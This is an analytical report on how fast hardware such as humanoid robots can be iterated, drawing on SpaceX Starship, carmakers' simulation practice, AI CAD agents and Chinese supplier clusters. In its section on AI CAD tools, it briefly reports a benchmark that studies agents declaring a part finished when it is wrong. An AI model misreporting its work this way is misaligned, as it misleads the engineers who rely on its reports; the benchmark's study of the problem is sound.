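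SpaceX calls Starship's hardware generations blocks. The first flights of Blocks 1 and 2 were 21 months apart, and those of Blocks 2 and 3 were 16 months apart. The median gap between generations for the robot makers was 21 months. Starship's gaps are short for a machine far larger and more complicated than a humanoid, but they suggest that frequent flights give a company more evidence about each generation without necessarily making the next one arrive much sooner.

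Fast testing also didn't prevent two failures in the same part of a flight. SpaceX lost the ships on Flights 7 and 8, seven weeks apart, during their first engine burns. The Flight 9 ship survived its first burn but lost control after a fuel leak. The time between flights may have been too short to find and fix the causes, or the faults may have been too basic to the new design to repair in ships already built.

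SpaceX has flown three versions of the Raptor engine, the first on the early prototypes, the second on Flights 1 to 11 and the third since Flight 12. Engines are the part of Starship that SpaceX tests most heavily in parallel, because each rocket carries 33 in the booster and 6 in the ship. If a fault affects one engine in 50, a flight has a 55 percent chance of including at least one faulty engine. A humanoid with 28 identical body actuators offers a similar advantage, because ten robots running at once would test 280 actuators.

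### How much the record proves

SpaceX has clearly built and flown rockets at a remarkable rate, but it's much harder to say how much of that comes from its method, because nobody has also developed Starship more cautiously for comparison.

The record looks less impressive against the company's own targets. In November 2024, Kathy Lueders, the general manager of its Texas launch site, said SpaceX hoped to catch a ship within about six months and to launch as many as 25 times in 2025. It launched five times that year, and the catch took two years. SpaceX counted Flight 1 as a success because the flight's main goal was to clear the pad.

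Regulators caused some of the delays. SpaceX struggled to get permission for SN9's flight from the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American launches. It's hard to tell how much this delayed the flight, since SN9 also needed a new flap after its fall and two replacement engines after ground tests.

The method is also expensive. Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's massive Starship booster explodes in Gulf of Mexico* puts SpaceX's own spending on the rocket at $15 billion or more, without giving a source. That is $1 billion for each full flight, although much of it paid for factories, pads and engines that SpaceX will keep using. At McKinsey's highest estimate of $150,000 per robot, the same money would buy parts for 100,000 humanoids.

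Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, is the obvious comparison with SpaceX because it tends to do more work on the ground before flying. Its New Glenn rocket reached orbit on its first flight in January 2025, 20 months before Starship did. But New Glenn is smaller and discards its upper stage, so its engineers did not have to bring that stage back through the atmosphere. The two companies also differ in money, staff and experience of launching satellites. Universe Today's *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* reports that NASA plans to test moon landers from both companies in orbit in 2027, so neither has a decisive lead on landers.

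Reuse has taken longer than any other goal, and engineers learn how long a vehicle lasts only after they recover one. SpaceX has caught three boosters and flown two of them again, according to *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*, but it has yet to catch a Block 3 booster. IBTimes UK notes that catching one ship provides no evidence about inspections, refurbishment or repeat launches.

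### Other companies that iterate

*Iterative Cycles Enable Rapid Delivery of Complex, Innovative Products* (US Government Accountability Office, 2023) examined how 14 successful companies develop products that combine hardware and software. It found that they start with a broad need instead of a fixed list of requirements and move through cycles of design, validation and production that often overlap. Users give feedback throughout, and the aim is a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that customers would value.

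Danfoss, a Danish maker of motor drives and hydraulics, provides the most useful figure for estimating what a robot company might gain, because motor drives are closer to robot joints than rockets are. Its representatives said that sprints of two or three weeks had helped cut the average time to bring new products to market from over 35 months in 2017 to under 20 months in 2021. That is a speed-up of about 1.75 times, achieved before the current generation of AI tools.

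But Danfoss supplied its own figures, and the average could also have fallen because it developed simpler products. According to GAO, leading companies also save time without speeding up their cycles. They drop or postpone features that threaten the schedule, freeze the hardware once it is good enough, and add functions later through software. A robot company could ship sooner by leaving out a difficult hand, but it would still have to develop the hand.

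The study is weak support for SpaceX's method, because SpaceX is one of the 14 companies. GAO also chose companies with records of success, so the study can't show how many others worked the same way and failed. The US military rewrote its purchasing rules in 2020 to deliver new technology faster, and could in principle provide a broader test, but GAO later found that the military departments' policies don't consistently follow the practices in its study.

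### What robot developers can copy

Robots are much easier to test to failure than rockets. A humanoid that falls over damages itself and perhaps the floor, while Starship's Flight 1 damaged a launch pad and delayed the next flight by seven months. A robot team can repeat a failed test the same afternoon, without a launch licence, and can usually examine the broken robot. After most Starship flights, SpaceX had only video and sensor data to study because the ship had sunk.

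Starship also does paid work while SpaceX tests it. Flights 14 and 15 each carried 26 satellites for Starlink, the company's internet service, and tested the ship's landing afterward. Tesla plans to do something similar by leasing early Optimus robots to warehouses, where each robot would produce thousands of hours of evidence instead of 22.

Long-lead parts make SpaceX's overlapping builds harder for robot teams to copy. SpaceX welds its tanks from stainless steel and makes its own engines, so it can change both without waiting in an outside supplier's queue. A robot team that wants to try ten different knees may need ten different reducers, each with a lead time of weeks or months. It can order them all in advance and accept that it will never use most of them, much as SpaceX accepted the loss of SN12 to SN14. Unused reducers cost far less than unused rockets, so the team should probably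 buy more than it expects to need.

Slow wear is the biggest difference between the two problems. The booster's engines fire for about two and a half minutes during ascent, and the ship finishes its first burn about eight minutes into the flight. If a leak or a weak engine destroys the rocket during launch, SpaceX finds out within ten minutes and can start on the next design. A robot's knee might have to last 10,000 hours, and even the accelerated bearing test described earlier took 62 days.

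Ten rounds of that test would take 20 months, not counting redesign or new parts. A company with 100 test benches could try 100 combinations of gear, grease and seal in a single two-month round. Under the model of Loch and colleagues, slow tests like this should be run in parallel. But the company would gain only about 2.51 standard deviations, far short of 15.4, because nobody could use the results of one design to improve the next until the 62 days were over.

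## Replacing physical tests with simulation and prediction

If a team could calculate how long a bearing will last, it would not have to run the bearing for 62 days to find out. Engineers already calculate a great deal before they order parts. The number of physical tests they can skip depends on the simulation gap, which is the difference between how a simulated robot or part behaves and how the real one does.

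### What engineers can calculate before building

Engineers find the stress in a part using finite-element analysis, which divides the part into thousands of small blocks and calculates how each one deforms under load. For a solid metal part with known loads, the calculated stress is usually within about 10 percent of the measured value. Even so, if fatigue life falls with the eighth power of stress, which is plausible for a machined aluminium bracket, a bracket under 10 percent more stress than calculated lasts less than half as long. The loads are less certain than the stress calculation, since nobody knows in advance how hard a humanoid will fall.

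The same method works for magnetic fields, so engineers can usually predict a motor's torque to within several percent before building it. Heat is harder to predict because it flows from the windings through glue, steel and aluminium at a rate that depends on how tightly the surfaces fit together.

Rigid-body simulators use the torque at each joint and the mass of each link to calculate how a robot moves. The equations are nearly exact for stiff parts, so most of the error comes from the inputs. Siemens (2026), which sells design and simulation software, says that approximate values for mass and inertia make real humanoids perform differently from virtual ones. Cables, connectors and grease are easy to leave out of a model. If a 30 kg torso has its centre of mass one centimetre further forward than in the model, the ankles have to supply about 3 Nm more just to stand still. Teams also train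 control software in these simulators, so the software learns to control a body slightly different from the real one.

Friction is a common source of large errors in joint simulations. It changes with load, speed, temperature and the condition of the grease, but many simulators represent it with one or two constants. If an engineer assumes that a knee's reducer passes on 80 percent of the motor's power and the real one passes on 70 percent, the motor has to produce 14 percent more torque than predicted, which creates 31 percent more heat. A motor predicted to settle at 60 °C in a 20 °C room would reach about 72 °C.

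Many simulators also leave out backlash, the slack between gear teeth that makes a real leg lag behind its motor until the teeth touch. Contact is hard to simulate because a foot strike lasts a few milliseconds and depends on fine details of both surfaces. To run quickly, robot simulators usually treat the foot and the floor as rigid and let them overlap slightly. This works tolerably for walking on a flat floor but much less well for fingers turning a screw. Silicone and rubber stiffen in the cold and slowly change shape under load, so engineers have to measure the particular material they are using.

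Simulations normally model a part as designed, but manufactured parts vary slightly. Software can simulate thousands of these variations, but only after someone has measured how much real parts vary. Predictions of wear also depend on life tests.

### Calibrating simulated actuators

Robot teams narrow the gap between simulation and reality by calibrating the simulated joint against a real one. They drive an actuator through many movements, record its position, speed and torque, and adjust the simulator's friction, delay and stiffness until the simulated joint matches the recordings. Another method replaces the simulator's actuator equations with a small neural network that predicts torque from the joint's recent movements. Researchers at ETH Zurich did this in 2019 for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and the controllers they trained in simulation worked on the real robot.

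Teams often compensate for the remaining error with randomisation, which means training the controller on thousands of simulated robots with slightly different masses and friction. The controller can then handle the real robot as another variant. However, a controller trained for a wide range of bodies tends to move more cautiously than one trained for a specific robot.

The start-up Humanoid says its two-legged robot walked stably 48 hours after final assembly, and that this typically takes weeks or months. The company modelled the robot precisely in 3D so that the prototype would closely match the simulation. It then trained the walking controller on 52.5 million simulated seconds, about 20 months of walking, in two days. The robot took its first real steps with a controller trained on only 3.2 million simulated seconds. The company says the robot needed little randomisation to withstand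 pushes of up to 350 newtons, roughly the weight of 36 kg.

If that is accurate, the simulated actuators matched the real ones well enough for walking. They could still match poorly for heat or precise hand movements, since a walking controller measures and corrects its errors many times a second.

Calibration also needs an actuator to measure. A team that buys its actuators can calibrate them once and reuse the result in every robot design. A team that designs its own has to build one first, then repeat some of the calibration whenever it changes the gear or the grease.

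### Crash simulation and front-loading

Carmakers have been replacing physical tests with simulation for much longer than robot makers. Until the early 1990s, they could test a car's crash safety only once they had a structural prototype, perhaps halfway through development, according to the MIT thesis *Value Proposition Development of Early Stage Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis* (Alexander, 2009). New designs always had faults, so engineers filmed the crash, worked out a fix, built another prototype and crashed that. One model with a four-star safety rating took 120 physical crash tests, with cars that cost €450,000 each early in development and €5,000 once production had begun.

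One of Alexander's interviewees said that by 2009 engineers assumed simulated crashes were correct. They ran only a few tests on real cars and rarely found a failure that the simulation had missed. Simulation also shows damage where a camera cannot see. Alexander worked for Exa, which sold airflow simulation software, so he had a commercial interest in simulation, though not in crash software in particular.

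*The effect of "front-loading" problem-solving on product development performance* (Thomke and Fujimoto, 2000) proposes finding and solving problems earlier in development, which it calls front-loading. An earlier version, *Shortening Product Development Time through 'Front-Loading' Problem-Solving* (1998), describes two ways to do this: passing on what a company learned in previous projects, and using tools such as simulation to find problems sooner. *Shortening Lead Time through Early Problem Solving* (Fujimoto, 1997) reports that some Japanese carmakers cut engineering time from about 30 months to around 20 in the mid-1990s, and names front-loading as a key method. That is a speed-up of about 1.5 times, but how much of it came from simulation is unknown.

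Thomke's *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes 72 car projects in the United States, Europe and Japan between 1980 and 1999. He and Fujimoto found no significant overall fall in the number of physical prototypes per project. Western firms used more detailed crash models than Japanese firms, but built at least as many prototypes and took longer to develop a car. Some Japanese firms ran their first simulated crash within months of starting the layout, well before Western firms did. Their models were probably rough, but the results arrived while the design was still easy to change.

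Thomke suggests that tighter safety rules may have required more tests, and that some savings may have come too late to appear in his data. But managers also told him that paying for more simulation had led to more prototypes, because engineers who had spent decades learning from real crashes built extra cars to check the results. Some of those engineers were right to be sceptical, since the virtual tests were sometimes poor substitutes.

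AI agents would not have these habits, but whoever decides to skip a prototype still needs evidence that the simulation is right. For a while, the only way to get that evidence will be to run both the simulation and the physical test.

Carmakers have since relied more on simulation. Detwiler's *Bringing Vehicle Crash Simulation Closer to Reality* describes how Honda used to repeat the same tests on several rounds of prototypes and has become better at predicting the results. All the major carmakers still combine simulation with physical tests, according to NAFEMS (2024), an international association for engineering simulation. Regulators also require some crash tests on real cars.

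Simulation had made less progress with airflow when Alexander wrote. He calls prototypes critical for testing wind noise and cooling. Engineers looking for the best angle for a rear spoiler found that they could try a series of angles in a wind tunnel faster than they could simulate them. A robot team that can print a bracket overnight will sometimes also find a physical test faster than a simulation.

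Physical prototypes also mislead engineers. Engineers build them by hand and fill gaps with parts from older models, so they can dismiss a real fault as a quirk of the prototype. Alexander describes a car that went on sale before anyone noticed that driving with one window open made the cabin very loud. Clay models in a wind tunnel have no open windows, and nobody had run the expensive acoustic tests with a window down.

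Toyota's simulations missed a fault in the Prius. Gordon's *Digital Prototypes?* reports that Toyota increased its use of simulation and built fewer prototypes to save money, and that quality problems then rose. Toyota had to extend the warranty on the 2001 to 2003 Prius because a "check-engine" light kept coming on. The engine had run without trouble for hundreds of thousands of simulated miles, but certain American fuels left carbon deposits on the throttle body, which controls the air entering the engine, and the deposits took several years to cause trouble. Toyota kept its simulations and went back to building more prototypes, which staff from several departments drove on real roads.

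A simulation covers only the conditions its makers anticipate, so better equations would not have helped Toyota unless somebody had thought to include the fuel. Humanoids will encounter spilled drinks, dust, pets and people who lean on them. Factory robots face fewer surprises because the factory controls its floor and temperature.

### AI tools that draw and redesign parts

Language-model agents can now produce computer-aided design (CAD) models by writing code. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks in September 2026. The agents had to produce an editable model of a single mechanical part from a text description or an engineering drawing, and in some tasks also an edited version of the part.

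| Task | Number of tasks | Best average score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a part from text | 30 | 55% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Create a part from text, then edit it | 30 | 44% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Rebuild a part from a drawing | 40 | 85% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| All tasks | 100 | 61% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

These percentages are average scores, not the share of parts that the agents got right. Each part's score depends on how closely its shape matches a reference model and how many of the specified dimensions are correct, and it is zero if the part fails completely on either. Across all 13 systems, 30 percent of attempts scored zero. At least one system produced a perfect part on only 15 of the 100 tasks.

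The average score on the drawing tasks rose from 63 percent with Claude Opus 5 to 85 percent with its successor, Opus 5.5, using the same agent software. The editing score rose by only three points, and every system scored zero on five of the editing tasks. Editing matters more in a prototype cycle, where most of the work is changing a part that already exists. However, the agents also had to create the original part, and any mistakes in it lowered their editing scores.

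GPT-6 Astra took about 14 minutes and $3 per task, so a team could afford many attempts, but the team would have to know which one was right. The benchmark normally accepts dimensions within 1 percent of the correct value. On a 60 mm bearing seat, that is 0.6 mm, more than ten times what a proper fit allows. Chen and colleagues, who work for gNucleus AI, a company with an interest in CAD agents, state that their scores do not cover assemblies, stress or manufacture.

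Another benchmark, *BenchCAD* (2026), contains 17,900 programs for parts from 106 industrial families, about half of which follow published standards such as ISO's. Chen and colleagues describe CAD-bench, which simulates whether generated gears and screw threads work together but has only 17 tasks. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) examines agents that report success when the part is wrong. Its 13 tasks include 122 checks, and in one version an agent may not declare a part finished until it has seen measurements of the part's final shape.

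Agents can also redesign parts using simulation results. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, gave GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that a surgeon expands inside an artery to hold it open. The agent could change about 1,650 values in the stent's CAD model and run 15 simulations of about two hours each. After each round it read the results, worked out which bends were under the most strain and proposed up to three new designs. It reduced the strain in the bends by 32 percent, for $19 in model fees. Tosca, a commercial program that reshapes parts automatically, reduced it by about 10 percent with the same number of simulations.

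The agent used the results it was given rather than simply recalling good stent designs. When Starostina and colleagues secretly shuffled the results among the bends, it no longer aimed its changes at the ones actually under the most strain. On a simpler problem with only four values to adjust, a good conventional optimiser was competitive. The agents' advantage is therefore probably greatest for complicated parts, such as a gearbox housing with many ribs and mounting points.

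The improvement shrank under a more realistic simulation. An earlier design by the agent had 25 percent less strain in the model it was using, but 14 percent less in a second model that also included the crimping of the stent and damage to the metal. The two figures measure slightly different things, but a robot team should expect a similar drop, and perhaps another when it builds the part. Starostina and colleagues report checking the design with the second simulation, not with a physical stent. The CAD benchmarks don't involve physical parts either, so these scores are evidence about design work, not finished hardware.

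Engineers can speed up simulation with a learned surrogate, a neural network trained on the results of many simulations to estimate the result of a new one almost instantly. Porsche's *Efficient Vehicle Design with AI-Driven Simulation* describes engineers who trained and checked a surrogate with 548 crash simulations, then used it with a second AI method, which learns by trial and error, to find a better side skirt. The work took about 23 days of computing, most of it for the simulations. At about an hour each, simulating 3,000 variants directly would have taken around four months.

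A surrogate reproduces the errors of the simulator used to train it, and it can be badly wrong about designs unlike those in its training data. Surrogates are therefore better suited to late refinements than to developing a new kind of joint. Starostina and colleagues also cite AI agents that designed electric motors using both surrogate and finite-element calculations, and outperformed a search that used only finite elements on the same budget.

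Simulations can also have queues. The stent agent could submit three designs at once, but its simulations mostly ran one after another because the research group shared its software licences with colleagues. The more realistic check took 17 to 39 hours per run. These waits are easier to shorten than a supplier's backlog, because more licences and computers would reduce them.

### Fewer cycles or shorter ones

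In Humanoid's quick start, simulation shortened a prototype cycle but did not make one unnecessary. If a team normally spends four of its seven test weeks getting a new robot to walk, and simulation cuts that to two days, the 26-week cycle falls to 22.4 weeks, a speed-up of 1.16. If design also becomes ten times faster, the cycle falls to 15.2 weeks, a speed-up of 1.71, compared with 1.38 from faster design alone.

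Avoiding one cycle in a four-cycle project saves 26 weeks, while getting the robot to walk sooner saves about 14 weeks in total. But a single fault that the simulation misses can require another prototype. If a new design has five serious faults and simulation catches each with a probability of 80 percent, the chance that it catches all five is only 33 percent. Raising the probability for each fault to 95 percent increases that chance to 77 percent.

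The faults in Stoch-3 suggest that the chance of predicting a fault through simulation or calculation varies widely. A stress calculation with the right loads would probably have predicted that the torso would bend. A calibrated thermal model might have predicted that the heat sink was inadequate. Nobody could have calculated the wear on the robot's silicone feet without abrasion data for that material.

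The evidence for shorter development is stronger than the evidence for fewer prototypes. Japanese carmakers cut their engineering time by a third, while the number of prototypes per project hardly changed. Crash simulation eliminated many physical tests, but a carmaker runs many tests on each generation of prototypes, so going from 120 crashes to a handful may not reduce the number of generations.

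Humanoid's comparison of six leg designs is the best evidence from robotics that simulation can reduce the number of prototyping cycles. Siemens attributes the start-up's short development time to this kind of simulation, but it sells simulation software and is a partner in Humanoid's factory deployment, so it has an interest in that explanation. The time saved also includes the fast training of controllers and any time gained by buying parts and hiring quickly.

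### New materials and mechanisms

Sceptics argue that engineers can trust a simulator only where they already have physical data, so simulation helps least with the new materials and mechanisms that robots need most. The history of crash simulation partly supports them. *The impact of crash simulation on productivity and problem-solving in automotive R&D* (Spethmann, Thomke and Herstatt, 2006) draws on 29 interviews to trace its use at German carmakers over 35 years, and identifies five phases that each changed either productivity or the ability to solve problems. Over that period, carmakers had thousands of real crashes to compare with their simulations, and each new car resembled the last, with similar steel and welds.

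BMW's simulations accurately predicted how a whole car behaved in a collision, but the company also had to predict local damage to sheet metal and spot welds before it could make important design decisions virtually, according to Dassault Systèmes (2020), which supplied the software. A humanoid hand has many small parts whose failure matters as much as a weld's, and there is no 35-year record of robot hand failures.

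The objection is weaker when engineers can measure the missing property quickly. A team that wants to use a new silicone for fingertips could test five samples at three temperatures and three speeds. At 20 minutes per test, the 45 tests would take 15 hours, and the results would apply to every fingertip the team designs in that material. Ségas and colleagues needed only two long runs on a real Go2 to build a thermal model that improved its gait. In both cases, a small amount of physical data replaces much more prototype testing, and very capable AI would probably be good at choosing which measurements to make.

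Two kinds of data remain slow to collect. The first is data on changes over time, such as how the silicone wears, hardens or peels from the finger's bone after a million grasps. The second is data on unanticipated failures, as with the fuel deposits in the Prius. Engineers can't measure a property until they know it matters, and with a new mechanism they usually find out by running one until it breaks.

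## Nearby suppliers and iteration speed in China

A team that learns by breaking prototypes benefits greatly from replacing them quickly, and many Chinese robot makers work close to their suppliers. EngineAI, UBTech, Dobot and Leju are in Shenzhen, in the south. Unitree and DEEP Robotics are in Hangzhou, in the Yangtze River Delta, and AgiBot is in nearby Shanghai.

### How closeness saves time

Nearby suppliers most obviously save time on freight and customs. Protolabs quotes American customers delivery times 6 to 10 days longer for machined parts from abroad than for domestic ones. A team faces this delay every time it replaces a part, so it loses 18 to 30 days on a bracket that takes three attempts.

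Engineers can also visit the shop, which helps most with moulds because many need correcting. An engineer who lives nearby can measure the first sample the day it is made and agree on a correction with the shop on the spot, while an overseas customer has to wait for each sample to be shipped.

A team that can choose among many shops spends less time waiting for a machine. A machine that is busy 80 percent of the time has only a 20 percent chance of being free when a job arrives. If a team can choose among five such shops, and their busy times are unrelated, the chance that at least one is free is 67 percent. With 20 shops it is 99 percent. The advantage disappears when a boom fills every shop at once.

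Small orders are a nuisance for most factories because setting up the machine can take longer than cutting ten parts. In *Under the skin of America's humanoid robots*, a Wall Street Journal article (Huang, 2026), Kei Onishi, who heads the venture capital fund of Japan's Yamaha Motor, says Chinese suppliers are willing to take risks. They presumably accept small orders because a start-up that orders ten housings might later order ten thousand.

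Robot makers can also use parts and skills developed for other industries. Zhang Guibing, who runs the robotics unit of the carmaker Chery, estimates that about 70 percent of carmaking capabilities transfer to robots, Global Times (2026) reports. A Wuxi firm that forges car parts now makes housings for EYOU Robot, a Shanghai company that sold 95,000 complete robot joints in 2025. High-end robot hands that cost tens of thousands of yuan a few years ago now sell for around 10,000 yuan ($1,490), partly because their motors, sensors and drives have matured. Using an existing part saves a prototype team more time than fast delivery does, because the team doesn't have to wait for a mould or first samples.

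### One circuit board, ordered twice

Direct comparisons of the same robot part ordered in Shenzhen and in the West are hard to find, but published quotes for circuit boards allow a rough one. JLCPCB quotes two to five days for a bare four-layer board, such as a motor driver for a robot's knee, and usually another one or two for assembly. If a Shenzhen team sends its files on Monday, the assembled board could therefore be ready between Thursday and the following Monday, with a short courier trip after that.

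A team in the United States or Europe that orders from the same factory waits the same three to seven days, plus the time for freight and customs. If those add 6 to 10 days, as Protolabs' quotes suggest, the board arrives after 9 to 17 days. This is probably an overestimate, because Protolabs' figures may also reflect slower factories, and express couriers cost little for something as small as a circuit board. The team could order closer to home, but would probably have to pay for a quick-turn service to beat those times.

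The gap doubles if the first board has a connector on the wrong side. The figures in the table are for a team that finds the mistake and sends a corrected file on the day the board arrives.

| | Team in Shenzhen | Team overseas, same factory |
|---|---|---|
| First board arrives | Day 3 to 7 | Day 9 to 17 |
| Corrected board arrives | Day 6 to 14 | Day 18 to 34 |

The Shenzhen team is 12 to 20 days ahead after two attempts. If the board is on the critical path of the hypothetical 26-week cycle, this lead speeds up the cycle by a factor of 1.07 to 1.12.

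China's speed advantage is smaller for simple machined parts, because an American team with money can have them milled the same day. It is probably larger for parts that few Western shops make quickly, such as complete joints.

### What robot makers claim

Zhao Tongyang, the founder of Shenzhen-based EngineAI, told the state-owned newspaper Global Times during a trade fair that his company can source about 80 percent of its core components within 10 kilometres. The article does not explain which components count as core or whether the percentage refers to their number or their cost.

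Even if the figure is exact, assembly has to wait for the other 20 percent. Local suppliers help much more in the next round, when the team may only have to replace a housing and a board.

EYOU's brand director, Gu Jinghai, makes a similar claim about the Yangtze River Delta, saying robot joints there "can basically reach 100 percent domestic sourcing". Alexander Verl, a University of Stuttgart professor, also says China has a real ecosystem for drives, electronics and controllers, but neither man gives a delivery time.

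In a release on GlobeNewswire, TrendForce argues that a mature supply chain lets Chinese firms validate components, run pilot production and reach mass production quickly, but it does not say how long any of these steps takes. The release includes an index of how strongly each region's suppliers control key components. The index is based on expert judgement and measures market power, not development time.

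TrendForce's production figures imply that AgiBot, founded in February 2023, raised its average output about fivefold, from roughly 330 robots a month to 1,670. This suggests that suppliers could deliver far more joints at short notice, but it doesn't show how quickly AgiBot can change a joint that fails.

Huang cites a Morgan Stanley count of 28 humanoid models launched by Chinese companies in 2025, nearly three times the American number. That gap could come from a larger number of companies rather than faster work by each one. Unitree releases new robot generations no more often than its Western rivals do.

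Tesla's behaviour is more persuasive, because it has to pay for its choices. Huang, citing unnamed people familiar with the project, reports that Tesla has been building a team in China to work with suppliers for its Optimus robot, and that Tesla employees have visited makers of sensors, motors and other parts. These people describe preparations for mass production, so the team is better evidence of low prices and large capacity than of fast prototyping.

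Denain and Rivière also write that Chinese suppliers, robot assemblers and customers are in the same clusters, "which lets them iterate far faster" than Japan's dispersed reducer makers. Denain and Rivière don't measure the difference either.

### Chinese carmakers

Cars provide better numbers. China's newer electric carmakers take about 24 months to develop a model, compared with 40 to 50 months or more at older companies, according to McKinsey's *Automotive product development*. McKinsey estimated how much each practice saves from company announcements, outside data and interviews:

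| Practice | Months saved |
|---|---|
| More simulation and automated testing | 9 to 11 |
| Developing software separately from hardware | 3 to 10 |
| In-house parts and closer work with suppliers | 3 to 4 |
| Faster tooling | 1 to 4 |
| Simpler products and shared parts | 1 to 3 |
| Quicker decisions and better project management | 1 to 3 |

The savings add up to 18 to 35 months, but the actual gap is 16 to 26, so some of them probably overlap. In-house parts and suppliers account for only about an eighth of the total savings, and being close to suppliers explains only part of that. Closeness may also speed up tooling. If it explained all the savings in both categories, a 24-month programme would take 28 to 32 months without it, a speed-up of 1.17 to 1.33 times at most. By McKinsey's rough estimates, most of the Chinese lead comes from practices that a company could adopt anywhere.

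The age of models on sale is a less useful measure of the lead. *How China's new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla*, World Auto Forum's repost of a Reuters article, cites a finding by the consultancy AlixPartners that the average Chinese-brand electric or plug-in hybrid model on sale in China is 1.6 years old, compared with 5.4 years for foreign brands. Many of the Chinese brands are young, so their models would be new at any pace of development.

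Engineers at the car-parts supplier Bosch in Suzhou redesigned an electrical connector in six months, roughly half the time it would have taken in Germany, according to unnamed sources in Transport Topics' *'China Speed' Is the Global Auto Industry's New Benchmark*. Bosch would not comment on the project, but said that development times in China are typically much shorter. This is closer to a controlled comparison because both times are for the same company, though the German one is an estimate. The engineers, their hours and probably the approval process still differ between the two countries, along with the suppliers.

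Chery's work on its Omoda 5 suggests that suppliers' willingness can matter more than their proximity. In October 2023, the company sent engineers and suppliers at short notice to a test track in Shandong, outside its home province of Anhui. Over a weekend they planned new suspension and steering for European roads, and Chery began shipping the modified car six weeks later, according to Mint's *How China's Carmakers Beat Global Rivals* (2025). Riccardo Tonelli, who led the project for Chery, estimates that other carmakers would need well over a year, Farm Equipment reports. That would make Chery roughly nine times as fast, but the estimate comes from a Chery employee, and the company was modifying a finished car.

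There is also a limit to how much development time can be cut. Nissan's chief financial officer, Jérémie Papin, said that moving from digital models to physical production takes an "incompressible time" of about 12 months, according to TechSpot.

### How Unitree works

Unitree is the best test of the claims about robots because its August 2026 stock market listing forced it to publish details that most rivals keep private. It makes most of its own components, but ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* (2026), which analyses the filings, lists battery cells, flash storage and the main computing board among the exceptions. Unitree has its own lidar (laser sensors), cameras and hands, but customers can choose ones from outside suppliers instead.

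Companies that make parts in-house don't have to wait in a supplier's queue, get quotes or negotiate. They can also use one design in several products. Unitree sold 33,294 four-legged robots and 5,632 humanoids between 2023 and 2025, according to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). At 12 joints per robot, the four-legged ones alone contained about 400,000 actuators. The humanoids' joints are different, but the company had a lot of practice making and repairing motors and gears before it had many humanoid customers.

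Making parts in-house could therefore explain much of Unitree's speed, even without help from Hangzhou's suppliers, but it doesn't explain well why Chinese and Western firms would differ, since Tesla and Figure also design their own actuators. Unitree still has to buy materials, chips and magnets, and a company with many suppliers nearby can try making a part itself while it keeps buying the old one.

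Unitree's development budget is surprisingly small. The table takes its revenue and research and development (R&D) spending from Unitree's prospectus.

| Year | Revenue (million yuan) | R&D (million yuan) | R&D as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 159 | 50 | 31% |
| 2024 | 393 | 70 | 18% |
| 2025 | 1,699 | 145 | 9% |

The 2025 figure is about $21 million, about half the yearly cost of the 200 engineers at $200,000 each in the earlier example. With spending on that scale, Unitree has released four series of walking humanoids since August 2023. Lower wages and cheap parts each explain some of this. Managers credit in-house core components for their control of costs, according to *宇树科技 IPO路演* (郑, 2026), a report on the company's investor presentation. Unitree's humanoids earned a gross margin of 63 percent in 2025, so each 100 yuan of sales cost 37 yuan to produce.

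According to ChinaTalk, Unitree has spent most of its R&D budget on hardware, but it plans to spend almost half of the money from its listing on AI models. That is about 673 million yuan a year for three years, more than four times its whole R&D budget in 2025. Unitree can already build robots quickly, and it evidently expects its next gains to come from software.

### Undemanding customers and shorter tests

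Unitree's customers, most of them researchers, are another reason it can move fast. Most other non-industrial buyers use the robots "for show", in shops, performances and tourist sites, ChinaTalk reports. A laboratory can tighten a loose joint and carry on, and a dancing robot works for only a few minutes at a time. A maker selling to such customers could ship about a year earlier if it ran a 1,000-hour life test instead of a 10,000-hour one, both at normal load. Any wear that the shorter test missed would appear while customers were using the robots.

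Chinese carmakers also do less durability testing, averaging about 600,000 kilometres compared with around 3 million at foreign brands, according to AlixPartners figures in TechSpot. With 20 test cars each covering 1,000 kilometres a day, the shorter programme would take 30 days instead of 150. The four months saved are about as much as McKinsey attributes to in-house parts and suppliers. McKinsey attributes the testing gains to simulation, but some of them evidently come from testing less.

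John Paul MacDuffie, who studies Chinese production methods at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transport Topics that "much of the speed" comes from starting production before validation is complete and from overlapping the stages. The cars seem to be less reliable as a result. A JD Power survey found that vehicle dependability in China had fallen for the second year in a row, and the best Japanese and American joint ventures did better than local brands.

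Robot suppliers have also begun to worry about reliability. Gu told Global Times that, as large-scale deployment approaches, his side is focusing less on whether it has the parts and more on whether they are good and reliable. EYOU adopted the car industry's quality system because robotics had no standard of its own. If Chinese robot makers start selling mainly to factories, longer tests may reduce their lead.

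### Long hours and state money

Working hours also affect iteration speed. Transport Topics reports that the lights at Geely's research centre near Ningbo are sometimes on all night, and that European labour rules would not allow the extra shifts. A 120-hour job takes three weeks with one 40-hour shift a week, but five days with three eight-hour shifts a day. AI could give Western teams most of this advantage in design because software can run overnight, but a machine shop would still need night staff or robots to load its machines.

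The effect of state money is harder to separate from that of proximity, because the money helped create the supplier clusters. The Chinese government has spent at least $230 billion on electric vehicles since 2009, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies estimate cited by Transport Topics. Robot makers now use the motor, battery and parts suppliers that this money supported. Subsidies can also keep more factories open than the market needs, and the spare capacity shortens the wait for parts.

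Direct grants seem to matter less to Unitree. The company books most of them as "other income", which came to 28.5 million yuan in 2025, according to its prospectus. That is about a fifth of its R&D spending and less than 2 percent of its revenue. The figure excludes other support, such as investments by state-backed funds, several of which own shares in the company.

### Moving to the suppliers

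Foreign companies have mostly responded by moving work to China. Renault developed its electric Twingo at its Shanghai research centre and will buy 40 percent of the parts, by value, from mainland China. Nissan is investing at least 10 billion yuan in China to develop electric cars for export, and had launched three of ten planned models when Transport Topics reported on the programme. One of the three, the N7, sold surprisingly well, but sales are weak evidence about development speed. The halved time for Bosch's connector is still the most direct evidence.

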